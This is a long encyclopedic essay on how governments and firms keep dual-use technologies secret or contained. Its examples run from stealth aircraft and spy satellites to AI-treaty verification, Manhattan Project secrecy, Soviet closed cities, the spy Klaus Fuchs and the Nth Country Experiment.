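# Secret and Contained Development of Dual-Use Technologies

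## What it means to develop a technology in secret

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Uranium enrichment is the standard example, since one plant can make both fuel for power stations and material for nuclear bombs. Rockets, satellites, drones, encryption and artificial intelligence (AI) are also dual-use. Governments developed some of these technologies for years inside closed laboratories, as the United States did with nuclear weapons in the wartime Manhattan Project. Others spread through companies and universities regardless of what governments wanted.

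Secret development is work whose existence, content or purpose the developers hide from outsiders. Contained development is work that stays inside a few authorised institutions, whether or not outsiders know about it. Secrecy fails when an outsider discovers something the developers were hiding, whereas containment fails when an outsider can do the work.

### Why almost every technology is dual-use

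The European Union's export rules define "dual-use" items as those, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary on the Union's legal website. Because the definition depends on what an item can do and not on what the buyer intends to do with it, it covers an enormous range of goods.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. Soldiers and civilians both want to move loads, break rock, take pictures from above and scramble messages. Even weapons tend to have civilian uses. Artillery brings down avalanches before they become dangerous, armoured vehicles carry valuables, and the shaped charges that pierce armour also dig holes for industry.

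Technologies differ in how far they are dual-use. A country that gave up artillery would lose little in civilian life beyond a method of avalanche control, while one that gave up satellites would lose navigation, communications and weather forecasts. Governments often want to restrain a rival's military use of a technology while keeping the civilian benefits for themselves, and the difficulty of doing so depends on how the two uses overlap. Vaynman and Volpe grade this overlap by distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses) and integration (how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology).

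### What a developer can hide

A developer may hide that a project exists. The US Air Force did this with the F-117, the first operational aircraft designed to evade radar. It first flew on 18 June 1981, and the first unit was ready for operations in October 1983, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Lockheed F-117A Nighthawk*. The Air Force did not admit that the aircraft existed until November 1988, and even then the official photograph revealed little because it showed the aircraft from an oblique angle. Five months later, the trade magazine Aviation Week printed a grainy telephoto picture that showed the full silhouette and the sweep of the wings, according to the magazine's *From The Archives*.

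A developer may instead admit to the work and hide what it has found. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two American AI companies, announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing models that neither company had released. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did disclose that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the "post-quantum" standards, a newer family of encryption methods that the US standards agency NIST has issued. The companies had a reason to reveal that much, because they wanted everyone else to move to the newer methods quickly, and it would have been hard to ask for that without revealing that something was wrong with the older ones.

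The third possibility is to let people see the project but mislead them about its purpose. CORONA, the first satellite to photograph the ground for intelligence, was meant to find Soviet missile launch sites and factories. The public knew it as the Air Force's Discoverer programme, according to the CIA's *CORONA* (2015), a short history on the agency's website. Rocket launches are hard to hide, so lying about their purpose was more practical than denying that they took place. CORONA collected more than 800,000 images, which the US government released only under an order of February 1995.

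A secret is shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding information from them but not what it is, and deep when they do not know that the secret exists. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988, and Pozen (2010) took it up in *Deep Secrecy*. Pozen treats shallow and deep as the ends of a continuum, and places a government secret along it by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

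The depth of a secret matters to anyone trying to monitor a technology, because people who know that a secret exists can decide whether to look for the rest. The cryptographic findings are a shallow secret, and every capable mathematician now has a reason to search for them. The F-117 was a deep secret for most of the 1980s, at least to the general public. CORONA was also a deep secret to anyone who believed its cover story, even though its launches were public.

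A 2013 US Department of Defense instruction sets out a similar scale for "special access programs", which are classified projects with tighter protection than ordinary classified work (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). Officials may admit that an "acknowledged" program exists. The existence of an "unacknowledged" program is itself classified, as it once was for Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket intended for missile defence. For the most sensitive programs, called "waived", the department may limit disclosure to eight senior members of the congressional defence committees.

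### Secrecy is different from containment

The American hydrogen bomb was a contained project that was publicly announced. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), dated 31 January, Harry Truman said he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, to continue with "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". That July, in *Statement by the President Regarding a Request for Supplemental Appropriations*, Truman (1950) asked Congress for $260 million to build more plants for this purpose, and mentioned that their output might also serve as fuel for power. The public could therefore learn that the project existed, what it was for and part of what it cost. The government kept secret how to make the weapon, and restricted the work to institutions it had chosen.

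An unannounced commercial product is the reverse case, secret but not contained. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, whose capabilities outsiders could not know. But no government had confined this kind of research to authorised laboratories. The companies themselves decided to restrict access and tighten security. They consulted closely with the US government on what to disclose and when, which gave officials influence over what those two companies published, but not over a third company that might find the same thing.

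Contained development can include people outside government. Lockheed, a private company, built the F-117 under contract after winning a competition that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held in 1975, according to Lockheed Martin's *What is Operation Nighthawk Landing?* The state was the customer and decided who could take part. Today, under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5205.07* (2024), officials must limit access to a special access program to the smallest number of people necessary. Each person needs a security clearance and a valid "need to know", and must help carry out or oversee the program.

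### Four questions that decide whether secrecy is feasible

Whether a given technology can stay secret or contained turns mostly on four questions.

1. How large is the footprint? The footprint is the buildings, power, materials, purchases and people by which outsiders can notice a project. Computing for AI shows how it can be large and still change quickly. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), researchers put the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at about 130 megawatts, enough that a study of the electricity grid might reveal it. They add that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might generate the power covertly. They also give a rate of improvement in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. If that continued for five years, the same computing would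 need roughly a tenth of the power.

2. Who funds and employs the developers? A government that pays for all the work can forbid publication and keep the product off the market. A company that lives by selling things has to show them to customers sooner or later. Money also affects how many developers there are. Vaynman and Volpe point out that technologies which begin as commercial products tend to be cheaper than those born in the military, because competition drives down the cost of development, and cheap technologies are easier for more people to take up.

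3. How easily can others reach the same knowledge? They may steal it, work it out afresh or hire someone who has it. The cryptographic weaknesses had always been there in the mathematics, and two companies found such weaknesses separately. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They have an obvious interest in that argument, as they do the research. Their separate finds support it somewhat, though two leading American laboratories with comparable models are a weak guide to how soon a less well-equipped group would get there.

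4. Does military use look different from civilian use? A battleship does not look like a cargo vessel. A net for clearing debris out of orbit, on the other hand, looks a lot like a weapon for bringing down satellites. Where the uses look alike, a developer can leave the site in full view and hide only its purpose.

Whether outsiders can detect a project does not determine whether its work stays secret. A large data centre is easy to find from its power supply, but if commercial data centres look the same from outside, finding it reveals very little about what it is used for. A small research group leaves almost nothing to find, but if ten other groups are working on the same problem, one of them may make the same discovery.

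### Missed projects and false alarms

Outsiders monitor a technology to get warning of a dangerous project while there is still time to respond, to verify that the parties to a treaty are complying, and to deter cheating by making would-be cheats expect to be caught. The CORONA satellites served the first two purposes. They looked for Soviet missile sites, and when Vice President Al Gore announced the release of their images in 1995, he credited satellites with giving the United States "the confidence to pursue arms control agreements". Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), says the agency's inspections of civilian nuclear work provide all three benefits. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the agency's rules, which define the formal objective of those inspections as "timely detection" of diverted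 nuclear material and deterrence "by the risk of early detection".

A monitoring system can deter cheating at a lower detection rate than it needs to give reliable warning. Suppose a government would lose four times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating successfully. If it weighs expected gains against expected losses, it should hold back once it believes the chance of detection is above one in five. A system that detects about one in five projects may therefore deter many cheats, but it would still miss about four in five of the projects that went ahead anyway. Deterrence also depends on what governments believe about the system, so if they underestimate its detection rate, it will deter fewer of them than if they knew the true rate.

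Monitors can make two kinds of error. They miss a project when they fail to notice it or take it for something innocent, and they raise a false alarm when they take an innocent activity for a hidden project. The two have to be measured separately, because a monitor who accused everyone would never miss a project but would give nobody a reason to believe the accusations. Cochran describes how the numerical goals that the IAEA's technical advisers proposed for inspections in 1977 included both a probability of detection and a probability of raising a false alarm.

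Concern about undetected projects motivates much current work on AI agreements. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could evade limits on AI by putting undeclared computing on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal it. According to the paper, it is unclear whether anyone could build such centres at the scale needed to train the most advanced models.

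False alarms also do damage. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union feared that the United States could convert its Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered a civilian craft, to attack satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the shuttle to be included on the list of banned systems. The Americans replied that the shuttle would have no such role, but they struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to check. Vaynman and Volpe count such disputes among the reasons the talks stalled. Other scholars put more weight on the general worsening of relations after 1979, though Vaynman and Volpe say the talks were in trouble before then.

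False alarms become a serious problem when innocent sites greatly outnumber guilty ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of them secretly did forbidden military work, and that a monitoring method flagged 90% of the guilty sites and 5% of the innocent ones. It would flag nine guilty sites and about 25 of the 490 innocent ones, so nearly three in four flags would be false.

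A second method with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged sites, would clear all but about one of the innocent ones. It would also miss another guilty site, leaving eight caught and two missed. The improvement depends on the two methods erring independently. If a convincing civilian exterior fools both a satellite analyst and a visitor at the gate, the second check adds much less than calculated here.

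## How nuclear weapons work was kept in state laboratories

### The physicists' own censorship

Physicists tried to keep nuclear research secret three years before the US Army took charge of it. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, split the uranium nucleus by firing neutrons at it, a process later called fission. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about this since 1933. In February 1939 he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, head of the French work on fission, suggesting that they might have to stop publishing.

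Weart established from letters and interviews, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), that only two groups were then running the decisive experiment, Joliot's in Paris and one at Columbia University in New York. By mid-March both knew that fission released neutrons, though not exactly how many. Szilard persuaded the Columbia group to hold back its papers. He and his friends then proposed that physicists keep submitting results to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. The physicists would send copies to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised support.

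Joliot refused to keep his results secret. He disliked secrecy in principle, and he feared that a rival would publish first and take the credit his team needed to raise money. He also doubted that papers passing between four countries could stay out of Germany. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed. The agreement needed only two groups to keep quiet about this experiment, but it failed because either could gain at the other's expense by publishing.

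A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. The US government declined to help, and at a meeting of its uranium committee that April, an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary. Szilard withheld a paper of his own and persuaded others to do the same. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, had answered Szilard's first appeal for secrecy with "Nuts!" This time, at a senior colleague's request, he withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as the "moderator" that a reactor needs to slow its neutrons. Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn the common form of uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission.

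In June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee withheld the sensitive ones and promised the authors eventual publication under the original date. Bernstein's *Secrets* recounts that when researchers in California discovered plutonium that December, they sent their letters to the *Physical Review* as usual, but the details appeared only after the war. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the government's official account of the bomb project, called the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication". It added that papers soon stopped coming in anyway, because most of the country's physicists had gone into war work.

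The carbon measurement may have been the most valuable thing the physicists withheld. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is a guess, and it depends on a German error that secrecy left uncorrected but did not cause. Secrecy also misled allies. French physicists who escaped to England had committed themselves to heavy water too, and the British followed them.

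Censorship protected the results of American nuclear research, but it also showed anyone who followed the journals that there was a secret. A Soviet physicist noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the American rules. Alex Wellerstein, a historian whose book *Restricted Data* (2021) follows American nuclear secrecy from these beginnings to the present, identifies the physicist as Georgii Flerov in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* (2013). He adds that a group of Indian physicists also worked out that a bomb programme was under way by paying attention.

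### Hiding a project of 125,000 people

The Army took over the work in June 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. Employment peaked two years later at 125,310, according to a once-secret personnel report examined in Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives a rounded 130,000 and compares the project's plant, payroll and labour force to those of the American car industry. Many more people than that had to keep the work secret, because workers who left were replaced. About a fifth of the construction workers at one site left every month, and Wellerstein estimates that half a million people, or roughly one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945. According to an estimate in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, the project was using more than half of the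 Army's construction labour and steel in 1943.

The Army could not hide sites that large, so it tried to keep people from understanding what they saw. It put the main plants in thinly populated places. Workers enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, where the government forced about 1,200 residents to move. A much smaller staff of at most a couple of thousand designed the bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico.

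Inside the sites, Groves enforced "compartmentalisation", under which people learned only what their own job required. A committee of civilian scientists had already adopted the rule in 1940, partly to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. Groves extended it to purchasing, where the project divided orders for raw materials among many suppliers. According to Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of *Restricted Data*, Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon. At the peak that would have been about 1,250 people.

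Compartments also slowed the work. Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that compartments had kept American scientists from realizing in the autumn of 1940 that they could make enough U-235, the rare fissile form of uranium, for a bomb. British scientists, who were free to compare notes, reached that conclusion in 1941 and passed it on. Szilard was not a neutral witness, since he resented the rules and admitted that he and his colleagues broke them. But the history of one enrichment method supports him. Groves knew in December 1942 that the Navy was running a pilot plant for it, yet the Manhattan Project did not use the method until 1944. By Szilard's account, the project used it then only because at least two scientists had broken the rules to pass on the information. At Los Alamos, the scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to relax the rules and held regular meetings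 where division leaders shared their problems.

Press censorship was voluntary. On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, who ran the wartime Office of Censorship, asked editors not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission or any equivalent, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Newspapers agreed with the officer in charge at Hanford not to write about the site, and in return he promised to make sure they got the news when it broke.

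The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the war, and most of Congress did not know what the money was for. *Origins of the nuclear black budget* (2011) says that Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, feared appropriations committees would dismiss an atomic bomb as science fiction. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that in 1944 Congress authorised $800 million through an innocuous clause that only eight legislators understood. Groves counted seven congressmen who had been officially informed. In a memorandum to his superior at the War Department, Patterson (1945) reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress over the project's size and cost. He also recalled that the department had refused to let the Truman Committee, a Senate inquiry into war spending, visit Hanford. Harry Truman,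 the committee's namesake, learned the secret only when he became president.

The budget secrecy protected the project from the people who funded it as well as from the enemy. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, said as much in 1950, when the Secretary of the Air Force asked him about running missile development the same way. Nichols thought the degree of secrecy needed "to avoid interference" would be impossible to establish in peacetime.

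The government also needed to control uranium. On 1 June 1940 Alexander Sachs, a New Yorker who had urged President Roosevelt to support uranium research, met two scientists and an admiral to discuss approaching the Belgian company that mined the metal in the Congo. According to Smyth, Sachs approached the company shortly afterwards. By 1943 the government's uranium purchases had priority over purchases of every other mineral. The *Minerals Yearbook* for that year reported this, noted that the rest was "buried in War Department secrecy", and added that physicists were using most of the supply to study uranium isotopes as a source of energy.

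### What leaked, and to whom

The project's security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks and took corrective action in more than 1,200 cases, according to the official history summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most of the leaks came from careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

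The most serious newspaper leak came from John Raper, a columnist on holiday, whose article about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico appeared in the *Cleveland Press* on 13 March 1944. Raper named Los Alamos, put its population at five to six thousand, identified Oppenheimer as the man in charge, and passed on gossip that no mechanic there could finish a piece of work and that people had heard tremendous explosions. He also reported popular guesses about the work, including poison gas and a beam that would stop the engines of German aircraft. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) ranks the article first because a spy who knew some physics could have seen from these details that the site was worth investigating. The head of security at Los Alamos did not think he could have prevented the leak, since the site had employed thousands of local construction workers. Censors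 stopped *Time* magazine from running a related story. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

Germany and Japan seem to have learned nothing from the article. The British were secretly recording captured German physicists at Farm Hall, a house in England, when news of Hiroshima arrived. The physicists were astonished, and some suspected the announcement was propaganda. Wellerstein thinks their surprise was genuine. He has found little evidence of what either country knew, though some accounts imply Japanese scientists were suspicious. He attributes much of the outcome to luck. By 1944 most American physicists could guess what was going on at Los Alamos, as Oppenheimer told the Senate. Shortly before Hiroshima, it was an open secret among Washington journalists and politicians that the Army was working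 on an atomic weapon.

The Soviet Union learned nearly everything, although Groves had meant to keep the secret from it too. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that he had a terrible new weapon, Stalin seemed unimpressed, probably because he already knew about it from Klaus Fuchs and other spies. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security forces tapped telephones and opened mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos.

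The 1,500 investigations are a poor measure of how safe the secret was, because a spy, unlike a careless talker, avoids speaking where someone may report it. The official history credits patriotism and loyalty to the fighting men, more than the threat of prosecution, with keeping workers quiet. Those motives would restrain almost anyone from helping Germany, but they did much less to restrain a scientist who thought that a wartime ally deserved to know.

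### Restricted Data

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb could be built, which Wellerstein and others regard as the most important secret of all. On 12 August 1945 the government released Smyth's official account, soon known as the Smyth Report, which described how the project was organised, the physics of chain reactions and the basic methods of making fissile material. Officials reasoned that its contents were already common knowledge among specialists, would come out soon, or would not help another country much. It sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it avidly in translation. The report also showed scientists from the project the limits of what they could safely discuss.

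Congress then had to decide what nuclear information to keep secret in peacetime. The first draft of what became the Atomic Energy Act, from December 1945, would have freed "basic scientific information" and restricted "related technical information". Legislators could not separate the two. One witness told the Senate that in his experience they ran into each other "in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet espionage in Canada and the United States arrived early in 1946, and the final law of 1 August covered both kinds of information.

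The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, covering all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, or "born classified", as officials later put it. This applies even if the government didn't pay for the work, so in principle a physicist without a security clearance could work out something new at home and have no right to possess the result. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death. Harris (2021), in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, notes that this automatic secrecy is an interpretation of the statute, though officials have largely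 worked on that basis.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Army, found the category awkward to enforce against outsiders. Forbidding a physicist to publish would confirm that his article contained real secrets, and approving it would vouch for its accuracy, so the commission usually declined to comment. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes one early test, a manuscript that nine young physicists wrote to show that scientific secrecy was futile. In 1950, however, the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. Officials have only once gone to court against a publisher who refused such a request, over an article in *The Progressive* in 1979, and they dropped the case. They also stretched the category to cover information that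 might embarrass the commission, including experiments in which doctors injected terminally ill patients with plutonium without their consent.

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) restricted both material and knowledge, although Shapin writes that it enshrined the idea that only knowledge needed guarding. Under the act, the commission owned all fissionable material in the country and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Anyone transferring mined uranium needed a licence, except for unimportant quantities. The clauses on information were more unusual, but the ownership clauses kept private companies out of the business entirely.

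In 1954 Congress opened nuclear work to private companies. President Eisenhower had proposed in December 1953 to share peaceful nuclear technology with the world, and the new Atomic Energy Act began by declaring that atomic energy is "capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes". The act hardly changed the definition of Restricted Data, but it did change the test for releasing it. The commission had been allowed to declassify only what it could publish without "adversely affecting" national security, whereas now it had to judge whether publication posed an "undue risk". From April 1955 companies could apply for permits to see secret data that bore on civilian uses. Under the 1946 act the U.S. government had assumed that helping a country build reactors helped it towards a bomb. It now accepted that risk and relied on international inspection to contain it.

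### The Soviet closed cities

The Soviet government contained its bomb project by building towns around it. Between 1946 and 1957 it founded ten closed cities, most of them in the Urals and western Siberia, to design warheads, make plutonium, enrich uranium and assemble the weapons. They did not appear on any map, and in unclassified papers each went by the name of another town and a number, so Sarov, the first design centre, was called Arzamas-16. Sarov's restricted area covered 232 square kilometres inside a double fence. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* (Bukharin, 2004) describes a further zone outside the fence where every resident needed a permit and outsiders could not stay overnight or pick mushrooms.

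Groves lost a large share of his construction workers every month. The Soviet state instead used prisoners, from at least 15 labour camps holding about 100,000 people. It avoided sending anyone whose sentence would soon end, and afterwards moved the prisoners to remote camps and regions. Free workers signed non-disclosure agreements, had their letters censored, and at first could leave only on business. It was 1957 before all residents received passes for day trips. Bukharin also credits patriotism and a sense of purpose with keeping people quiet.

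These measures hid the work much better than they hid the cities. By 1965 American intelligence had identified every Soviet site that made fissile material, largely from satellite and aerial photographs. But in a July 1964 estimate, American analysts judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union was enriching much uranium by centrifuge, a method that spins uranium gas at high speed and uses much less power than the older process of gaseous diffusion. In fact, a pilot centrifuge plant had been running since 1957, and the full industrial plant was complete by 1964.

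The Soviet state lost revenue by keeping its use of centrifuges secret. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge after the war, went home and patented a design that the Soviet programme considered its own. Soviet officials decided not to object, because a complaint would have revealed that they were using centrifuges. One participant later complained that never patenting the machine abroad had done enormous economic damage. A company that depended on selling enrichment would have found it much harder to ignore Zippe's patent.

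### Why the monopoly held, and where civilian power weakened it

Only governments wanted atomic bombs. Private firms such as DuPont helped build the Manhattan Project's plants, but the government was their only customer, so secrecy cost them no sales. Nuclear electricity gave them other customers. Shapin counts 17 civilian nuclear power plants in four countries in 1960, 90 in 15 countries in 1970 and 253 in 22 countries in 1980. Companies could not design, sell and run these plants without knowledge that the 1946 act had made secret, and foreign governments with their own nuclear industries resented American control over it. Tony Benn, the British minister of technology, wrote in his diary in 1968 that Britain was "absolutely tied hand and foot" to the Americans because it could not pass on nuclear technology without their permission. Warheads never had a civilian market, and their design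 stayed secret long after reactor technology had been released.

The scarcity of material was a more lasting barrier than the scarcity of customers. In the 1940s the Soviet Union had few sources of good uranium ore, and Wellerstein thinks this delayed its bomb more than any lack of information did. By 1965 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the American commission, conceded that many countries had uranium and scientists of their own. The American government had also given up its exclusive title to fissile material. A 1964 amendment extended government control to material "whether owned by the Government or others", according to notes to the US Code that CustomsMobile reproduces. But having ore was not enough to make a bomb. Enriching uranium had taken well over half of the Manhattan Project's budget, and it remained difficult after much of the physics was public. For this reason, an official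 American report of 1946 had recommended controlling materials instead of ideas. Wellerstein agrees, because a plan is much easier to send and hide than thousands of tons of ore.

At first, enrichment plants cost too much for private firms to build, whatever the law allowed. Centrifuges were relatively cheap and easy to conceal, and four American companies obtained permits to do their own research on them. In the mid-to-late 1960s the commission asked them to stop, and all four complied. Once cost no longer kept private developers out, the government had to exclude them by law, and it has continued to use that power. In 2001 the Secretary of Energy ruled that privately developed information about enriching uranium with lasers was Restricted Data. The law didn't apply abroad, though, and Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany went on to develop centrifuges together.

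During the war, workers were willing to live behind fences and reporters were willing to leave a story alone. Much of that willingness faded after the war. In November 1949, a senator arguing on live television for tighter secrecy let slip that American scientists were working on a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. Truman announced the hydrogen bomb programme two months later. The work still stayed in government laboratories, which suggests that wartime conditions better explain why the public knew so little about the first bomb than why only the state could build one.

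Wellerstein doubts that the secrecy achieved much. He thinks export controls on hard-to-make components, diplomacy and treaties do more to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and has said that abolishing secrecy tomorrow would not make the world measurably more dangerous. The record of declassification counts partly against his view. Between 1955 and 1978 the American government released a great deal of nuclear data, and some of it helped other countries' weapons efforts more than officials had expected. India's nuclear test of 1974 added to the concern, and in 1981 Congress let the Department of Energy restrict certain information that it had already declassified. Since the data was useless without materials, some of the countries it helped must have had them or a way to get them, such as a civilian power programme. An American official remarked in 1965 that the peaceful programme had made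 the extra cost of a weapon "very low" for any country with the technical ability to build one.

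## How state secrets are stolen, rediscovered or rebuilt

Fences and secrecy laws slowed the spread of nuclear knowledge, but much of it reached other countries anyway. Spies stole some of it, and outsiders rediscovered some of it from published science. Engineers in many countries also built their own versions of machines that the original owners would not show them. The time each route took roughly measures how effective the secrecy was.

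### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a communist physicist who had fled Germany for Britain, came to Los Alamos with the British team that joined the Manhattan Project. In June 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the laboratory would test the following month. Soviet designers, who included some of the best physicists in Europe, set out to copy it, and Stalin gave their work top priority. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi, reports that the copy still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the original.

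Estimates of the time Fuchs saved the Soviets are small. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a range of six months to two years, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History cites expert estimates of one to two years. Georgii Flerov, the Soviet physicist who had noticed the silence in American journals, thought the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). The Federation of American Scientists gives about two years for all the atomic spies together. These figures agree surprisingly well for estimates that nobody can test, and some of them may repeat one another.

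The intelligence officers and scientists best placed to know how much spying had helped the Soviet atomic bomb project also had reputations at stake. In the 1990s, some former officers claimed that their information was behind the bomb's success. The scientists were furious and published the secret record to show what they had done themselves. They admitted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but pointed out that it left many questions for them to solve.

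American forecasts provide a weak check on the estimates. In 1946 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949. That would fit a saving of a few months to four years. Espionage can't explain the whole difference, though, because according to a CIA history of the forecasts, the forecasters also made no allowance for what the Americans had published, for the help of German scientists, or for the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that a bomb would work.

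Fuchs could not supply reactors, plutonium or an industry to make them. Flerov stressed that the Soviet Union had to produce all of these at home. Wellerstein emphasises the shortage of uranium ore, and better drawings would not have sped up the mining either.

Britain had Fuchs himself, who ran the physics department at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, after the war. Several other British scientists had also worked on the American bomb, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut them off from further American help. They too began by trying to copy the wartime design, took longer than the Manhattan Project, and ended up with a significantly different weapon, which Britain tested in October 1952. The comparison suggests that neither stolen papers nor experienced people made the job quick. It does not show that the papers were more useful, because Britain put far fewer resources into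 the work than Stalin did.

American codebreakers identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decrypted Soviet cables. British police arrested him in February 1950, when the Soviet Union already had its bomb, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

### Designing a bomb from open literature

People can also rediscover a secret without any contact with those who hold it. In the 1970s American academics published a form of encryption that British codebreakers had already discovered. The same could happen with the atomic bomb. After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, analysts began to worry that an indefinite number of countries would follow, which they called the "Nth country problem". In 1964 the American government tested how easily others could work out the bomb's design. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with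 nuclear weapons" could design one from unclassified material, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

Livermore gave the task to two young physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers for calculations, but they had to avoid classified information. They still held security clearances, because any weapon design they produced would automatically be Restricted Data. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, since they might have guessed from an expert's raised eyebrows that they were on the right track. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, has posted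 the surviving reports.

The laboratory expected the experiment to take a year, but it took nearly three and required about three person-years of work. Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966 and put it through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They then toured government agencies, presenting their work in the style of a television news report. After their last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, finally told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

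The experiment made the task look harder than it was in some ways and easier in others. The physicists chose the more difficult of the two wartime designs, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and said they could have finished the other much sooner. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. But when officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and they worked at a weapons laboratory with good computers and a large stock of unclassified reports. The three also noted "possible security leak[s]" there, though the details remain secret.

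Dobson and Selden also never had to build anything. An appendix to their report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. The experiment therefore tested the cheapest part of a weapons programme, and experts judged the design without a test explosion. The result is good evidence that a capable state could design a crude atomic bomb without stealing anything, but much weaker evidence that a small group could make one. It also did not extend to the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, because Dobson and Selden saw no way to design a credible one without testing.

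The Department of Energy blacked out the bibliography when it released the reports, even though the physicists had worked only from unclassified publications. The redaction made some sense, because the list would save a newcomer time in choosing among many thousands of papers and would reveal which ones had led to a working design.

### The *Progressive* case

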